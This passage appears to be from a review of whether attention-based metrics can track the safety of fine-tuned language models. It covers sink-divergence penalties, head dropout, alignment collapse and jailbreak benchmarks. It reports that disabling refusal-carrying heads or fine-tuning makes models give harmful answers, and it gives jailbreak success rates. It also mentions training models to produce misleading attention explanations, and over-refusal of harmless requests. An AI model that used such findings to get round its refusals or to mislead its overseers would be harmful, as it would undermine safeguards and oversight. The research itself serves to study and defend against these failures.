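
Some researchers treat the attention pattern as a matrix and summarize it by its singular values. A matrix turns the unit sphere of input vectors into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Several methods for detecting hallucinations use spectral measures, which are measures built on singular values or eigenvalues.

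Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, proved a limit on what such measures can identify. They first divide each attention weight by the square root of the total attention that its target token receives:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_j}}, \qquad d_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

Transposing this matrix $M$, which they call an operator, swaps its rows and columns, so where token $i$ read from token $j$, token $j$ now reads from token $i$. They prove that any measure computed only from the singular values of $M$, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, has the same value for $M$ and its transpose $M^\top$. Such a measure therefore cannot identify which way information flows.

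Their example has two tokens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ and $M^\top$ both have singular values of 1 and 0, although the later token reads from the earlier one in $M$ and the direction is reversed in $M^\top$.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $(M + M^\top)/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $M_{\text{asym}} = (M - M^\top)/2$. Transposing leaves the symmetric part alone and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part, so the direction of flow is in that sign. The asymmetry coefficient measures how large the antisymmetric part is, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries:

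$$G = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{asym}} \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert}$$

For both matrices in the example, $G = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.25}\,/\,1 = 0.707$. The coefficient measures the amount of asymmetry but, like the spectral measures, has the same value in both directions.

Dahlem and colleagues also give a bound for measures that can differ between $M$ and $M^\top$. Suppose a measure $F$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the matrix. Since $M - M^\top = 2M_{\text{asym}}$, it follows that

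$$|F(M) - F(M^\top)| \le 2L\,\lVert M_{\text{asym}} \rVert$$

If a head's pattern is nearly symmetric, no measure with a modest $L$ can separate the two directions by much. The bound doesn't show that a measure will separate them when the asymmetry is large. Spectral measures can still indicate how easily information moves between groups of tokens. The bound has little to do with entropy, sink value or the distance between heads' patterns, since transposing the pattern generally changes these.

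The theorem matters less for chat models than it may seem. Tokens in these models never attend to later tokens, so the direction of information flow is fixed in advance. Transposing a real attention pattern would nearly always give a pattern the model cannot produce.

A related loss of information does affect chat models. Suppose a three-token prompt has a harmful word as token 1 and a harmless word as token 2, and both attend only to themselves. In one model, the last token gives 0.8 of its attention to the harmful word and 0.2 to itself. In another, the 0.8 goes to the harmless word instead. Both patterns are possible, and swapping the labels of tokens 1 and 2 turns one into the other, so they have the same singular values, asymmetry coefficients and entropies. However, the last token attends to the word that should trigger a refusal only in the first model.

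A change in $G$ may also come from attention sinks. Dahlem and colleagues show that if every later token gives at least a fraction $c$ of its attention to the first token, the $G$ of the attention pattern is at least $c/2$ for text of any length. They conclude that asymmetry in chat-style models depends largely on the mask and the sinks, and less on the content of the text.

Another difficulty is that the same change in a score can be a bad sign on one dataset and a good sign on another. The researchers found this in experiments on hallucination, not refusal. They measured conductance, which is low when attention has a bottleneck between groups of tokens and high when it spreads freely. On HaluEval, a general set of correct and hallucinated answers, 47.5% of the hallucinated answers were in the third of the data with the lowest conductance. On MedHallu, a medical set, 45.1% were in the third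 with the highest. The researchers estimate that it takes 50 to 100 labelled examples to find out which direction indicates hallucination.

Answer length was also a serious confounder. On HaluEval, length alone ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 96% of the time. After the researchers controlled for length, their conductance-related measures still did so 62% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so some real signal remained. Average entropy was almost unrelated to conductance and barely separated hallucinated answers from correct ones. Refusals are usually much shorter than harmful answers, so a study of refusal that averages attention over whole answers would also need to control for length.

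### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar problem before chat models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

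Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match a gradient-based measure of each word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

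Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text without finding a trained model that would produce them. They also argued that attention could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

They proposed better tests. One was to make the attention weights uniform and see whether performance fell. It hardly fell on two news datasets, so attention was unnecessary there and its weights could not be used to settle the dispute. In another test, they gave the trained network's attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a perfect score is 1, this model scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with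 weights from a network deliberately trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with uniform weights. The deliberately different weights also did much worse than the original ones on two sentiment datasets, though not on one about anaemia.

Later work also left the question open. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models to produce attention maps that mislead people. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that a method for training models to have very different attention worked for classification but failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

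I think Wiegreffe and Pinter made the stronger argument, though their reply supports only the modest claim that attention weights can carry information about which words matter, and this has to be tested for each task. A researcher could easily adapt their uniform-weights test to refusal by making a head's attention uniform and counting the refusals again. If the count didn't change, a shift in that head's pattern after fine-tuning would be weak evidence about safety.

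### Why an early reading can miss later damage

Even a metric that captured everything relevant about a model's current state might not predict how further training will change it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how fine-tuning that looks harmless at first can damage alignment later. The theory concerns all of a model's weights, not attention in particular.

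It starts from the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the model's answers respond to small changes in the weights. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, the loss of alignment is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta$$

Let $P$ be the projection onto the few directions in which $F$ is largest, which are the sensitive directions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts:

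1. Nearly all the sensitivity lies in those few directions.
2. Fine-tuning at first hardly moves the weights in them: $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them: $\lVert F^{1/2} P\, (\nabla g)\, g \rVert \ge \gamma$, with $\gamma$ above zero.

After training for a time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

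The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so movement in those directions comes mainly from the second term, which grows with $t^2$. The loss of alignment depends on the square of this movement, so it grows with $t^4$. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time $t$ multiplies the loss of alignment by 16.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this can happen. Suppose refusal depends only on $x$, the damage to it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$ for some constant $\lambda$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-y - xy$. Training starts at $x = y = 0$, where the gradient points entirely along $y$. As $y$ grows, the $xy$ term makes $x$ grow too. For small training time $t$, $y \approx t$ and $x \approx t^2/2$, so the damage is about $\lambda t^4/8$. Between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.4$, $y$ grows about fourfold while the damage grows about 260-fold.

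In this example, a check at the start of training would find no overlap between the gradient and the sensitive direction. A metric of total weight change would rise steadily from the beginning and would not show when the damage accelerated.

The law needs strong assumptions. The original model must be at its best on the alignment task or satisfy a similar local condition. The losses must be smooth, and training must follow the gradient continuously, whereas real training takes discrete steps on random batches. The time $t$ must be short enough for the approximation to hold but long enough for the curvature term to outgrow any initial overlap. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the bending must also be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

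The proof also leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law therefore holds only if this error is negligible, which the paper does not prove. The idea that damage can start slowly and then accelerate is more credible than the exact exponent.

The paper's experiments measured how far fine-tuning on seven datasets moved the weights of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, in the sensitive directions, but they did not test the exponent. With full fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated the datasets that made the models more harmful from those that did less damage. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because the calculation requires the finished weights, it could help detect a damaged model before release but could not predict the damage before training.

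One result does favour looking at attention. The sensitive directions overlapped more with changes in the query and key matrices, which determine attention patterns, than with changes in most other parts of the model. This fits poorly with Guo and colleagues' evidence that the main damage is in the last MLP, although the two papers used different models and measures.

Guo and colleagues' results support other parts of the theory. In their models, the strongest direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science questions. They also found that harmless examples caused a similar collapse whether their gradients conflicted strongly or weakly with safety, as one would expect if low initial overlap gave little protection.

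Behavioural tests can also miss later damage. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues) argues that a model that passes a fixed set of black-box tests may still lose its alignment after the next update.

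## Fine-tuning experiments that shift attention heads and measure harmful output

Fine-tuning experiments can test the link between attention and refusal more directly than surveys or proofs, because researchers measure the attention heads and the answers of the same model. In some experiments, researchers also use training to shift the heads in a chosen direction, then check whether the answers change too.

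In *Surgery*, Liu and colleagues shifted attention heads during fine-tuning and measured harmful output. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that a change in attention can track a change in safety. They study the case where a company fine-tunes a model on data uploaded by a customer. A share $p$ of the examples pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the company can't tell which ones. The company also has its own reference data, in which harmful requests come with either harmful answers or refusals.

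### Sink divergence and the share of harmful data

With the reference data, the company can compare how a head behaves on the two kinds of answer. The sink divergence of head $h$ is its sink value on the harmful answers $X_m$ minus its sink value on the refusals $X_r$:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)$$

If a head gives the sink token an average weight of 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals, its sink divergence is +0.07. If those weights are 0.30 and 0.34, the divergence is −0.04.

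About half of the heads had positive sink divergence and half had negative. This split alone is not evidence for the two distinct groups that Liu and colleagues describe, because any quantity that varies around zero has both positive and negative values.

Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary dividing line between heads, because sink values depend on text length. If a head ignores content and spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can read, the second token gives the first a weight of 1/2, the third gives it 1/3, and so on. The average is 0.071 for a text of 50 tokens and 0.025 for a text of 200. If refusals had 50 tokens and harmful answers 200, this head would have a sink divergence of −0.047 without responding to harm. Liu and colleagues describe no adjustment for length. As long as they measured every model on the same texts, length can't easily explain a difference between models,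 but it could put many heads on one side of zero for reasons unrelated to safety.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on data with a rising share of harmful examples, using three existing training methods, including a defence called Lisa. Lisa alternates between training on refusals and training on the customer's data, and limits how far the weights move in each phase. As the harmful share rose from 0 to 0.5, the number of heads with positive sink divergence under Lisa rose from 553 to 580. The harmful score, the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judge marks as unsafe, rose from 14.8% at a share of 0.1 to 20.1% at 0.4.

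The score of 14.8% matches Lisa's result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct elsewhere in the paper. That model has 1,024 heads, so the share with positive sink divergence rose from 54.0% to 56.6%, a small change for such a large difference in the training data. More than half the heads were already positive when the customer's data contained nothing harmful.

The count gives only the net change. An increase of 27 could mean that 27 heads crossed from negative to positive and none crossed back, which would be hard to explain by chance. It could also mean that 227 crossed one way and 200 the other. If each of those 427 heads were equally likely to cross in either direction, a gap of about 21 would be typical, so 27 would be unremarkable. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper gives only single values. The harmful score was also a little uneven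 at low shares. Under Lisa it was 14.8% at 0.1, 15.5% at 0.15 and 14.8% at 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also switched off heads from each group after fine-tuning. Disabling heads with positive sink divergence made the model less harmful, and disabling heads with negative sink divergence made it more harmful. One sentence in their paper reports that disabling positive heads increased harmfulness, but it almost certainly swaps the two groups by mistake. The experiment's figure caption, the paragraph's heading and the later statement of the hypothesis all contradict it. Their plain-language summary for ICML also links one group to safety and the other to harm, and their defence suppresses the harmful group.

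This is better evidence than the head counts because the two groups act as controls for each other. If switching off heads just damaged the model, the harmful score should have moved in the same direction for both groups. But the experiment removed each head's whole output, including what it copies from tokens other than the sink. It can therefore show that sink divergence helps find heads that affect the harmful score, but not that they affect it because of their attention to the sink.

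### Training against positive sink divergence

From these observations Liu and colleagues formed the hypothesis that the sign of a head's sink divergence reveals whether the head helps the model learn harmful patterns. To use this in a defence, they added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $f(w)$, where $w$ stands for all the model's weights:

$$\min_{w}\; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0, d_h)$$

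Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A head with negative sink divergence adds nothing to the penalty. If 553 of 1,024 heads each had a sink divergence of 0.01, the penalty at the default strength of 300 would be $300 \times 553 \times 0.01 / 1024 = 1.62$. At each training step, the method computes the ordinary loss on the customer's data and the penalty on a batch of reference data, then updates every weight to lower their sum.

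The penalty reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmful score to 8.42%, compared with 23.10% for plain fine-tuning and 13.88% for Lisa, the best of the six rival defences. The model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, of which 0 to 20% were harmful and the rest were school maths problems. Its average accuracy on the maths problems was 68.7% with the penalty and 65.6% with plain fine-tuning.

The harmful requests in these tests came from the same collection as the reference data, which could have made the defence look better than it is. But Surgery also lowered the harmful score on two other benchmarks, from 28.75% to 9.50% on HarmBench and from 30.91% to 12.95% on SORRY-Bench.

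The heads moved as intended. Liu and colleagues write that more than 96% of heads shifted towards the negative group, but about half the heads were already negative before training. In Llama, 30 heads still had positive sink divergence after training, so about 97% were negative, but only about half of all heads can have changed sign.

The number of positive heads is a poor measure of harm. Under Lisa, 27 more positive heads went with a rise of at least 5.3 points in the harmful score, or roughly 0.2 points per head. At that rate, the penalty should have lowered the score by almost 100 points, since it made nearly 500 heads negative. With a harmful share of 0.1, the score fell by only 18.7 points, from 27.6% to 8.9%.

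The results also varied with the training settings. The table compares plain fine-tuning with Surgery at a harmful share of 0.1. The first three rows use the default settings.

| Model and setting | Harmful score, plain to Surgery | Maths accuracy, plain to Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% to 8.9% | 64.7% to 68.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% to 8.2% | 77.0% to 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% to 11.3% | 90.7% to 89.7% |
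| Qwen2.5-14B, penalty strength 500 | 27.3% to 22.2% | 90.7% to 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, learning rate 10 times lower | 14.8% to 1.5% | 47.7% to 19.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, learning rate 10 times higher | 43.2% to 23.3% | 8.7% to 6.2% |

The Qwen result at strength 500 is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 300 had steadily lowered the harmful score, from 24.5% to 11.3%, but raising it further to 500 nearly doubled the score. If the stronger penalty made sink divergence still more negative, the metric improved while behaviour got worse. If it made training unstable, sink divergence may have got worse too. Liu and colleagues give no head counts for this run, so it is unclear which happened. On Llama, the same increase in strength lowered the score slightly, from 8.9% to 8.4%.

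The results at the two unusual learning rates show more about the limits of the harmful score than about attention. At the higher rate, Surgery still halved the score, to 23.3%, but two rival defences did better, and the model solved only 6.2% of the maths problems. At the lower rate, the score was 1.5%, but maths accuracy was only 19.4%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports that Llama-3 scored 75.7% on problems from the same collection before any fine-tuning. The two papers may have used different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that the penalty damaged the model. A judge can mark a useless answer as safe, so some of the fall in the harmful score may be due to lost ability.

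### The common-cause objection

In the Lisa experiment, the harmful data may have separately increased the number of positive heads and the harmful score. Training on harmful answers teaches the model to produce them and also changes how the heads process them. The two measures would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Suppose, for example, that each increase of 0.1 in the harmful share adds 5.4 positive heads and 2.2 points to the harmful score.

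| Harmful share | Heads with positive sink divergence | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 553 | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 564 | 15.7% |
| 0.4 | 575 | 20.1% |

These invented figures are close to the real ones at both ends, and the two quantities are almost perfectly correlated. But forcing the heads back to 553 at a harmful share of 0.4 would still leave the score at 20.1%. Liu and colleagues argue that the two quantities are causally connected because they rise together, but a common cause would also make them do so.

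A metric can still be useful if it shares a cause with harmful output. A company that finds more positive heads after training on a customer's data might reasonably suspect that the data contained something harmful. But the metric would then indicate what was in the training data, and it could fail when a model loses its refusals for another reason, such as harmless fine-tuning. It could also fail as a target, since improving it would not make the model's answers less harmful.

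The penalty experiment rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the harmful share of the customer's data is the common cause of sink divergence and harm. The researchers kept that data the same and changed the training loss, and both sink divergence and harm fell. The penalty itself might still be a common cause, because it updates every weight in the model using pairs of harmful answers and refusals. This could teach the model to treat the two differently in many ways besides attention to the sink.

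When the customer's data was only maths, with no harmful examples, the harmful score was 15.1% after plain fine-tuning and 5.5% after Surgery. Surgery's penalty therefore can't have worked by blocking harmful lessons in that data. It may have prevented the damage that harmless fine-tuning does to refusal, or it may have acted as additional safety training. Lisa and Surgery both train on refusals, but only Surgery has labelled harmful answers to contrast them with, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of attention sinks from the effect of the extra information.

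A second measure in the paper's appendix raises a more serious doubt. Liu and colleagues define a head's harmful divergence as the average length of its activation vector on harmful answers minus the average length on refusals:

$$k_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert c_h(x_i')\rVert - \lVert c_h(x_i'')\rVert\right)$$

Here $c_h$ is the activation of head $h$, $x_i'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, and $x_i''$ is a harmful request with a refusal. This measure also puts about half the heads in each group, but it groups 508 of Llama's 1,024 heads differently than sink divergence does. Chance alone would produce about 512 such differences, so on this model the sign of one measure is practically useless for predicting the sign of the other.

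On Llama, penalizing positive harmful divergence, which targets an unrelated half of the heads, worked almost as well as Surgery's penalty on positive sink divergence. At the best strength it reduced the harmful score to 9.4%, compared with 8.9% for Surgery, although 166 heads still had positive harmful divergence afterwards. On Gemma the difference was larger, at 11.6% against 8.2%. If positive sink divergence identified the heads that learn harmful patterns, the penalty on unrelated heads should have worked much less well. Training against one measure may also have lowered the other, which would weaken this evidence against the hypothesis. But the Llama result fits better with the idea that many penalties that contrast harmful answers with refusals make a model safer, whichever property of the heads they use.

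A researcher could help determine why the penalty makes the model safer by reversing its sign, so that training pushes heads towards positive sink divergence, and keeping everything else the same. If positive sink divergence contributes to harm, the model should become more harmful. If the benefit comes from contrasting the two kinds of answer, the model might become safer with either sign.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained attention patterns directly. They gave a model the same request with and without misleading or manipulative text around it. Their attention method lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each head's attention weights in the two versions, so that the head distributes its attention over the shared words in the same way. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to match the residual stream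 or the MLP activations instead.

Averaged over five models, the attention method gave the largest improvement against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), but the result was within the error bars of the residual-stream method. The researchers also found that all three methods acted through a single linear pathway in the residual stream, despite having different training targets. Attention patterns were therefore one of several targets that could produce this change. The adapters in this experiment could alter both what the heads copied and where they attended, which makes it even harder to attribute the improvement to attention patterns alone.

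Gautam and colleagues also studied a Gemma model that expresses distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. All three internal methods, including attention consistency, made this behaviour worse than in the untrained model, while training on the model's outputs nearly eliminated it. Making attention steadier can thus coincide with worse behaviour, at least outside jailbreaks.

The common-cause objection also applies in reverse, since an internal measure can stay normal while behaviour gets worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that after harmful fine-tuning a probe of internal states could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, although the models hardly refused any more. According to *Safety Anchor* (2026), defences that restrict a model's internals fail because large models have redundant internal routes by which harmful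 behaviour can return. Keeping sink divergence low could therefore block one route and leave others open, particularly if whoever supplied the training data knew about the penalty.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Sink divergence describes where a head looks when it reads harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* instead measures how much each head contributes to refusal. The researchers take the output $O_h$ of a head at the last token of a harmful prompt and project it onto the refusal direction $r$:

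$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

They rank the heads by this score separately for each prompt, switch off the highest-ranked ones, and use another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers. Because the score uses an absolute value, a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes strongly for it. The ranking therefore finds heads with a large effect along the refusal direction, whether or not they protect the model.

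The tests used 50 harmful prompts and four chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B. Switching off a moderate number of heads made all four models considerably more harmful. In one example, Llama-3 with 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, gave a detailed answer to a request it had previously refused. The top 50 heads were fairly consistent from prompt to prompt and lay mostly in the middle and upper layers. Other head-removal studies have found small groups of heads with a similar effect, though not always in the same layers.

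The harmful score became harder to interpret with many attention heads turned off. With 100 heads off, Qwen replied in 4% of cases that it wasn't sure what the user meant. This rose to 36% with 150 heads off and 46% with 200. The researchers rightly treat these answers as confusion and not as a recovery of safety. If the score levels off at this stage, that may only show that the model has stopped working properly.

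If refusal depends on a few heads, weakening those heads may be enough to defeat it. The researchers found that the eight highest-scoring heads had a lower combined score on jailbreak versions of harmful prompts than on the plain versions. But one jailbreak attack raised the score of one important head in Llama-2 while almost eliminating that of another. These measurements are also correlations, since a prompt that makes the model comply would probably lower the refusal signal whichever heads carried it.

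To spread refusal more widely, the researchers developed a training method called attention head-level dropout, or AHD. It switches off heads at random while the model practises refusing. The training data consist of 256 harmful instructions from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), an earlier paper on alignment that mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and of harmless instructions from Alpaca. The model's own answers serve as the targets. For an aligned model, the answers to the harmful instructions are mostly refusals. The training minimizes

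$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\!\left[-\log \pi_{0.5}(y \mid x)\right] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\!\left[-\log \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D_H$ and $D_B$ are the harmful and harmless instructions with their answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over each set, and the subscript of $\pi$ is the probability of switching off any given head. On harmful instructions each head has a 50% chance of being off. The method doubles the outputs of the remaining heads, which keeps the average total the same. On harmless instructions all heads stay on, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

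This should encourage the model to use more heads for refusal. Suppose one head contributes 0.8 to refusal and the others contribute nothing. During training, its contribution is 0 half the time and 1.6 the other half, so the model often fails to refuse and the loss is high. If eight heads contribute 0.1 each, the average is still 0.8, but all eight are off in only one of 256 cases. Using eight heads produces refusals much more reliably, so training should move the model towards that arrangement.

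After AHD training, the models became harmful much more slowly as the researchers switched off high-ranking heads. The researchers calculated a new refusal direction for each trained model, so the improvement does not come from using an outdated ranking. The improvement is unsurprising, because a model trained to refuse with half its heads off should tolerate the loss of heads. It confirms that the training worked as intended, and the tests with attack prompts link it to behaviour.

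The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under four automated attacks, before and after AHD. The last column gives the percentage of requests the models refused from OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38.0 to 0.67 | 71.0 to 0 | 80.0 to 0 | 100 to 0 | 79.1 to 81.1 |
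| Llama-3 | 100 to 0 | 100 to 1.3 | 74.0 to 0 | 100 to 0 | 62.6 to 60.2 |
| Qwen | 100 to 0 | 100 to 2.0 | 81.0 to 0 | 100 to 2.0 | 54.3 to 54.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 to 0.67 | 100 to 21.0 | 75.0 to 8.0 | 100 to 4.0 | 14.5 to 13.3 |

These improvements are very large, and they did not come from refusing more harmless requests. General ability also changed little. Llama-3's MMLU score, for example, fell from 65.0% to 63.8%. Qwen-2 remained the most vulnerable, giving harmful answers in 21% of cases under one attack and 8% under another. It was also the only one of the four models that rarely refused the harmless requests. AHD may therefore work best on models that already refuse readily, but four models are too few to establish this.

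### Same-data controls and rebuilt attacks

The main gap in the AHD study is the lack of a control trained on the same data without dropout. Unlike the original models, AHD models were trained for ten passes over additional refusals, with attention heads dropped during that training. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra refusals and how much came from the dropout.

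There is good reason to think the data alone could help. The 256 instructions came from a project that also used additional training to strengthen refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on 256 safety examples without head dropout made a Llama model refuse every plain harmful request in the benchmark. This doesn't show that ordinary training would have stopped jailbreaks, but it makes the missing control more important.

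The researchers chose to switch off heads with a probability of 0.5 because rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. They don't give attack results for the lower rates. The case for a causal role would be much stronger if, on the same data, each increase in the dropout rate reduced harm and spread refusal over more heads.

These attacks search for a prompt that succeeds on a particular model, so it also matters whether the researchers repeated the search on the trained models. A prompt built for the original model could fail on a trained one simply because the weights have changed, even if a new search would quickly find another that works. The paper does not state outright that the researchers repeated the search, but they probably did, because they ran each attack's official code, which normally searches against the model under test.

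Even rebuilt attacks might underestimate the remaining weakness, because their creators designed them without AHD in mind. A fair test would include an attacker who knows about the AHD training. The study also didn't test whether AHD models keep refusing after further fine-tuning. Extra safety training made Guo and colleagues' model less robust to such fine-tuning.

If results from the same-data control favoured AHD, they would support a link between robustness and the spread of refusal across heads. They would still not validate attention entropy, head diversity or sink value, because these don't measure what a head copies. Two models with equally varied attention patterns can differ greatly in how many heads contribute to refusal.

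### Choosing which heads to train

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, come closer to isolating attention patterns, although their aim was to protect general ability during safety training. They trained only the query matrices $W_Q$ of selected heads and froze the rest of the model. Changing a head's query matrix affects the model only by changing where that head attends, so any change in refusals in this experiment began with a change in attention patterns.

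To select heads, they gave each one a conflict score before training:

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2}\; \exp\left(\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}} - \tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

The first factor is 0 when the gradients for safety and general tasks point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. $\tilde{H}_{\text{gen}}$ is the head's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, for how much switching it off changes accuracy on general questions, and $\tilde{H}_{\text{safe}}$ is its rank for how much this changes refusal of harmful ones. A high score means safety training would change the head in a way that conflicts with its use in general tasks. The researchers call the method Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST).

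The same safety data was then used to train the quarter of heads with the highest scores, the quarter with the lowest, or a random quarter. The table gives scores averaged over three runs, and higher is better.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after (high, random, low) | General ability before | General ability after (high, random, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 91.8, 94.4, 92.6 | 66.1 | 56.0, 57.8, 61.3 |
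| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 77.3, 78.6, 81.5 | 76.9 | 54.8, 70.5, 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 70.2, 66.1, 65.1 | 35.5 | 19.3, 30.9, 32.5 |

The gains in safety are good evidence that changes in attention patterns can make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, including requests with jailbreak wording. This is an important reason to study attention, whichever metric is used. However, the choice of heads affected safety much less than general ability. On Qwen, the high-conflict and low-conflict quarters of heads differed by 4.2 points in safety and 18.5 in general ability. On Mistral, the high-conflict heads gave the safer model, but its general ability was 13.3 points lower than with the low-conflict heads.

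A random quarter of the heads worked about as well for safety as a carefully chosen quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few specific heads must change. If safety training caused large shifts in a quarter of the heads, their location would therefore not indicate how much safer the model had become, though it might be a better guide to how much general ability the model had lost. The conflict score predicted the loss of general ability per unit of safety gained fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95, although each correlation rests on only four groups of heads.

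## Comparisons of training methods: internal structure against attack results

Head dropout and the sink penalty were each combined with extra safety data, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect came from the data. Comparisons between training methods can partly avoid this problem. Researchers train several copies of one model on the same examples, using a different method for each, then compare the copies' internals and their resistance to attacks.

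Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared the internal structure produced by different training methods with attack results in three models. They conclude that the structure of refusal inside a model predicts weaknesses "that standard behavioral evaluation cannot detect". If they are right, safety testing needs structural metrics even when behavioural tests are thorough and easy to run.

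### Three training methods on three models

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning.* The model imitates answers to 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of risky questions.
- *Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning.* The model sees the same prompts, but the answers to imitate include written reasoning about whether the request is safe.
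- *ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization).* The model imitates preferred answers and also learns to make them more probable than rejected ones.

The training data were not fully matched across methods. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it, which is too small to contain all 16,000 harmless prompts. Any difference between ORPO and the other methods may therefore come from the data. Qwen3-8B may not have been a true base model either, because the researchers describe switching its thinking mode on and off, a feature of the released chat version.

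Each model received 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 prompts from StrongREJECT and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the attack success rates, the over-refusal rate and the component with the largest measured effect on refusal.

| Model and training | Largest effect on refusal | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
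| Llama, supervised | head 25, layer 30 | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | MLP, layer 31 | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | MLP, layer 40 | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | MLP, layer 39 | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, supervised | MLP, layer 32 | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
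| Qwen, reasoning | MLP, layer 31 | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rates in every model. The benefit of reasoning depended on the benchmark. In Llama, reasoning cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 34.3% to 6.7%, but on WildJailbreak the rate changed by only 2.5 points and the confidence intervals overlapped.

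### How activation patching locates refusal

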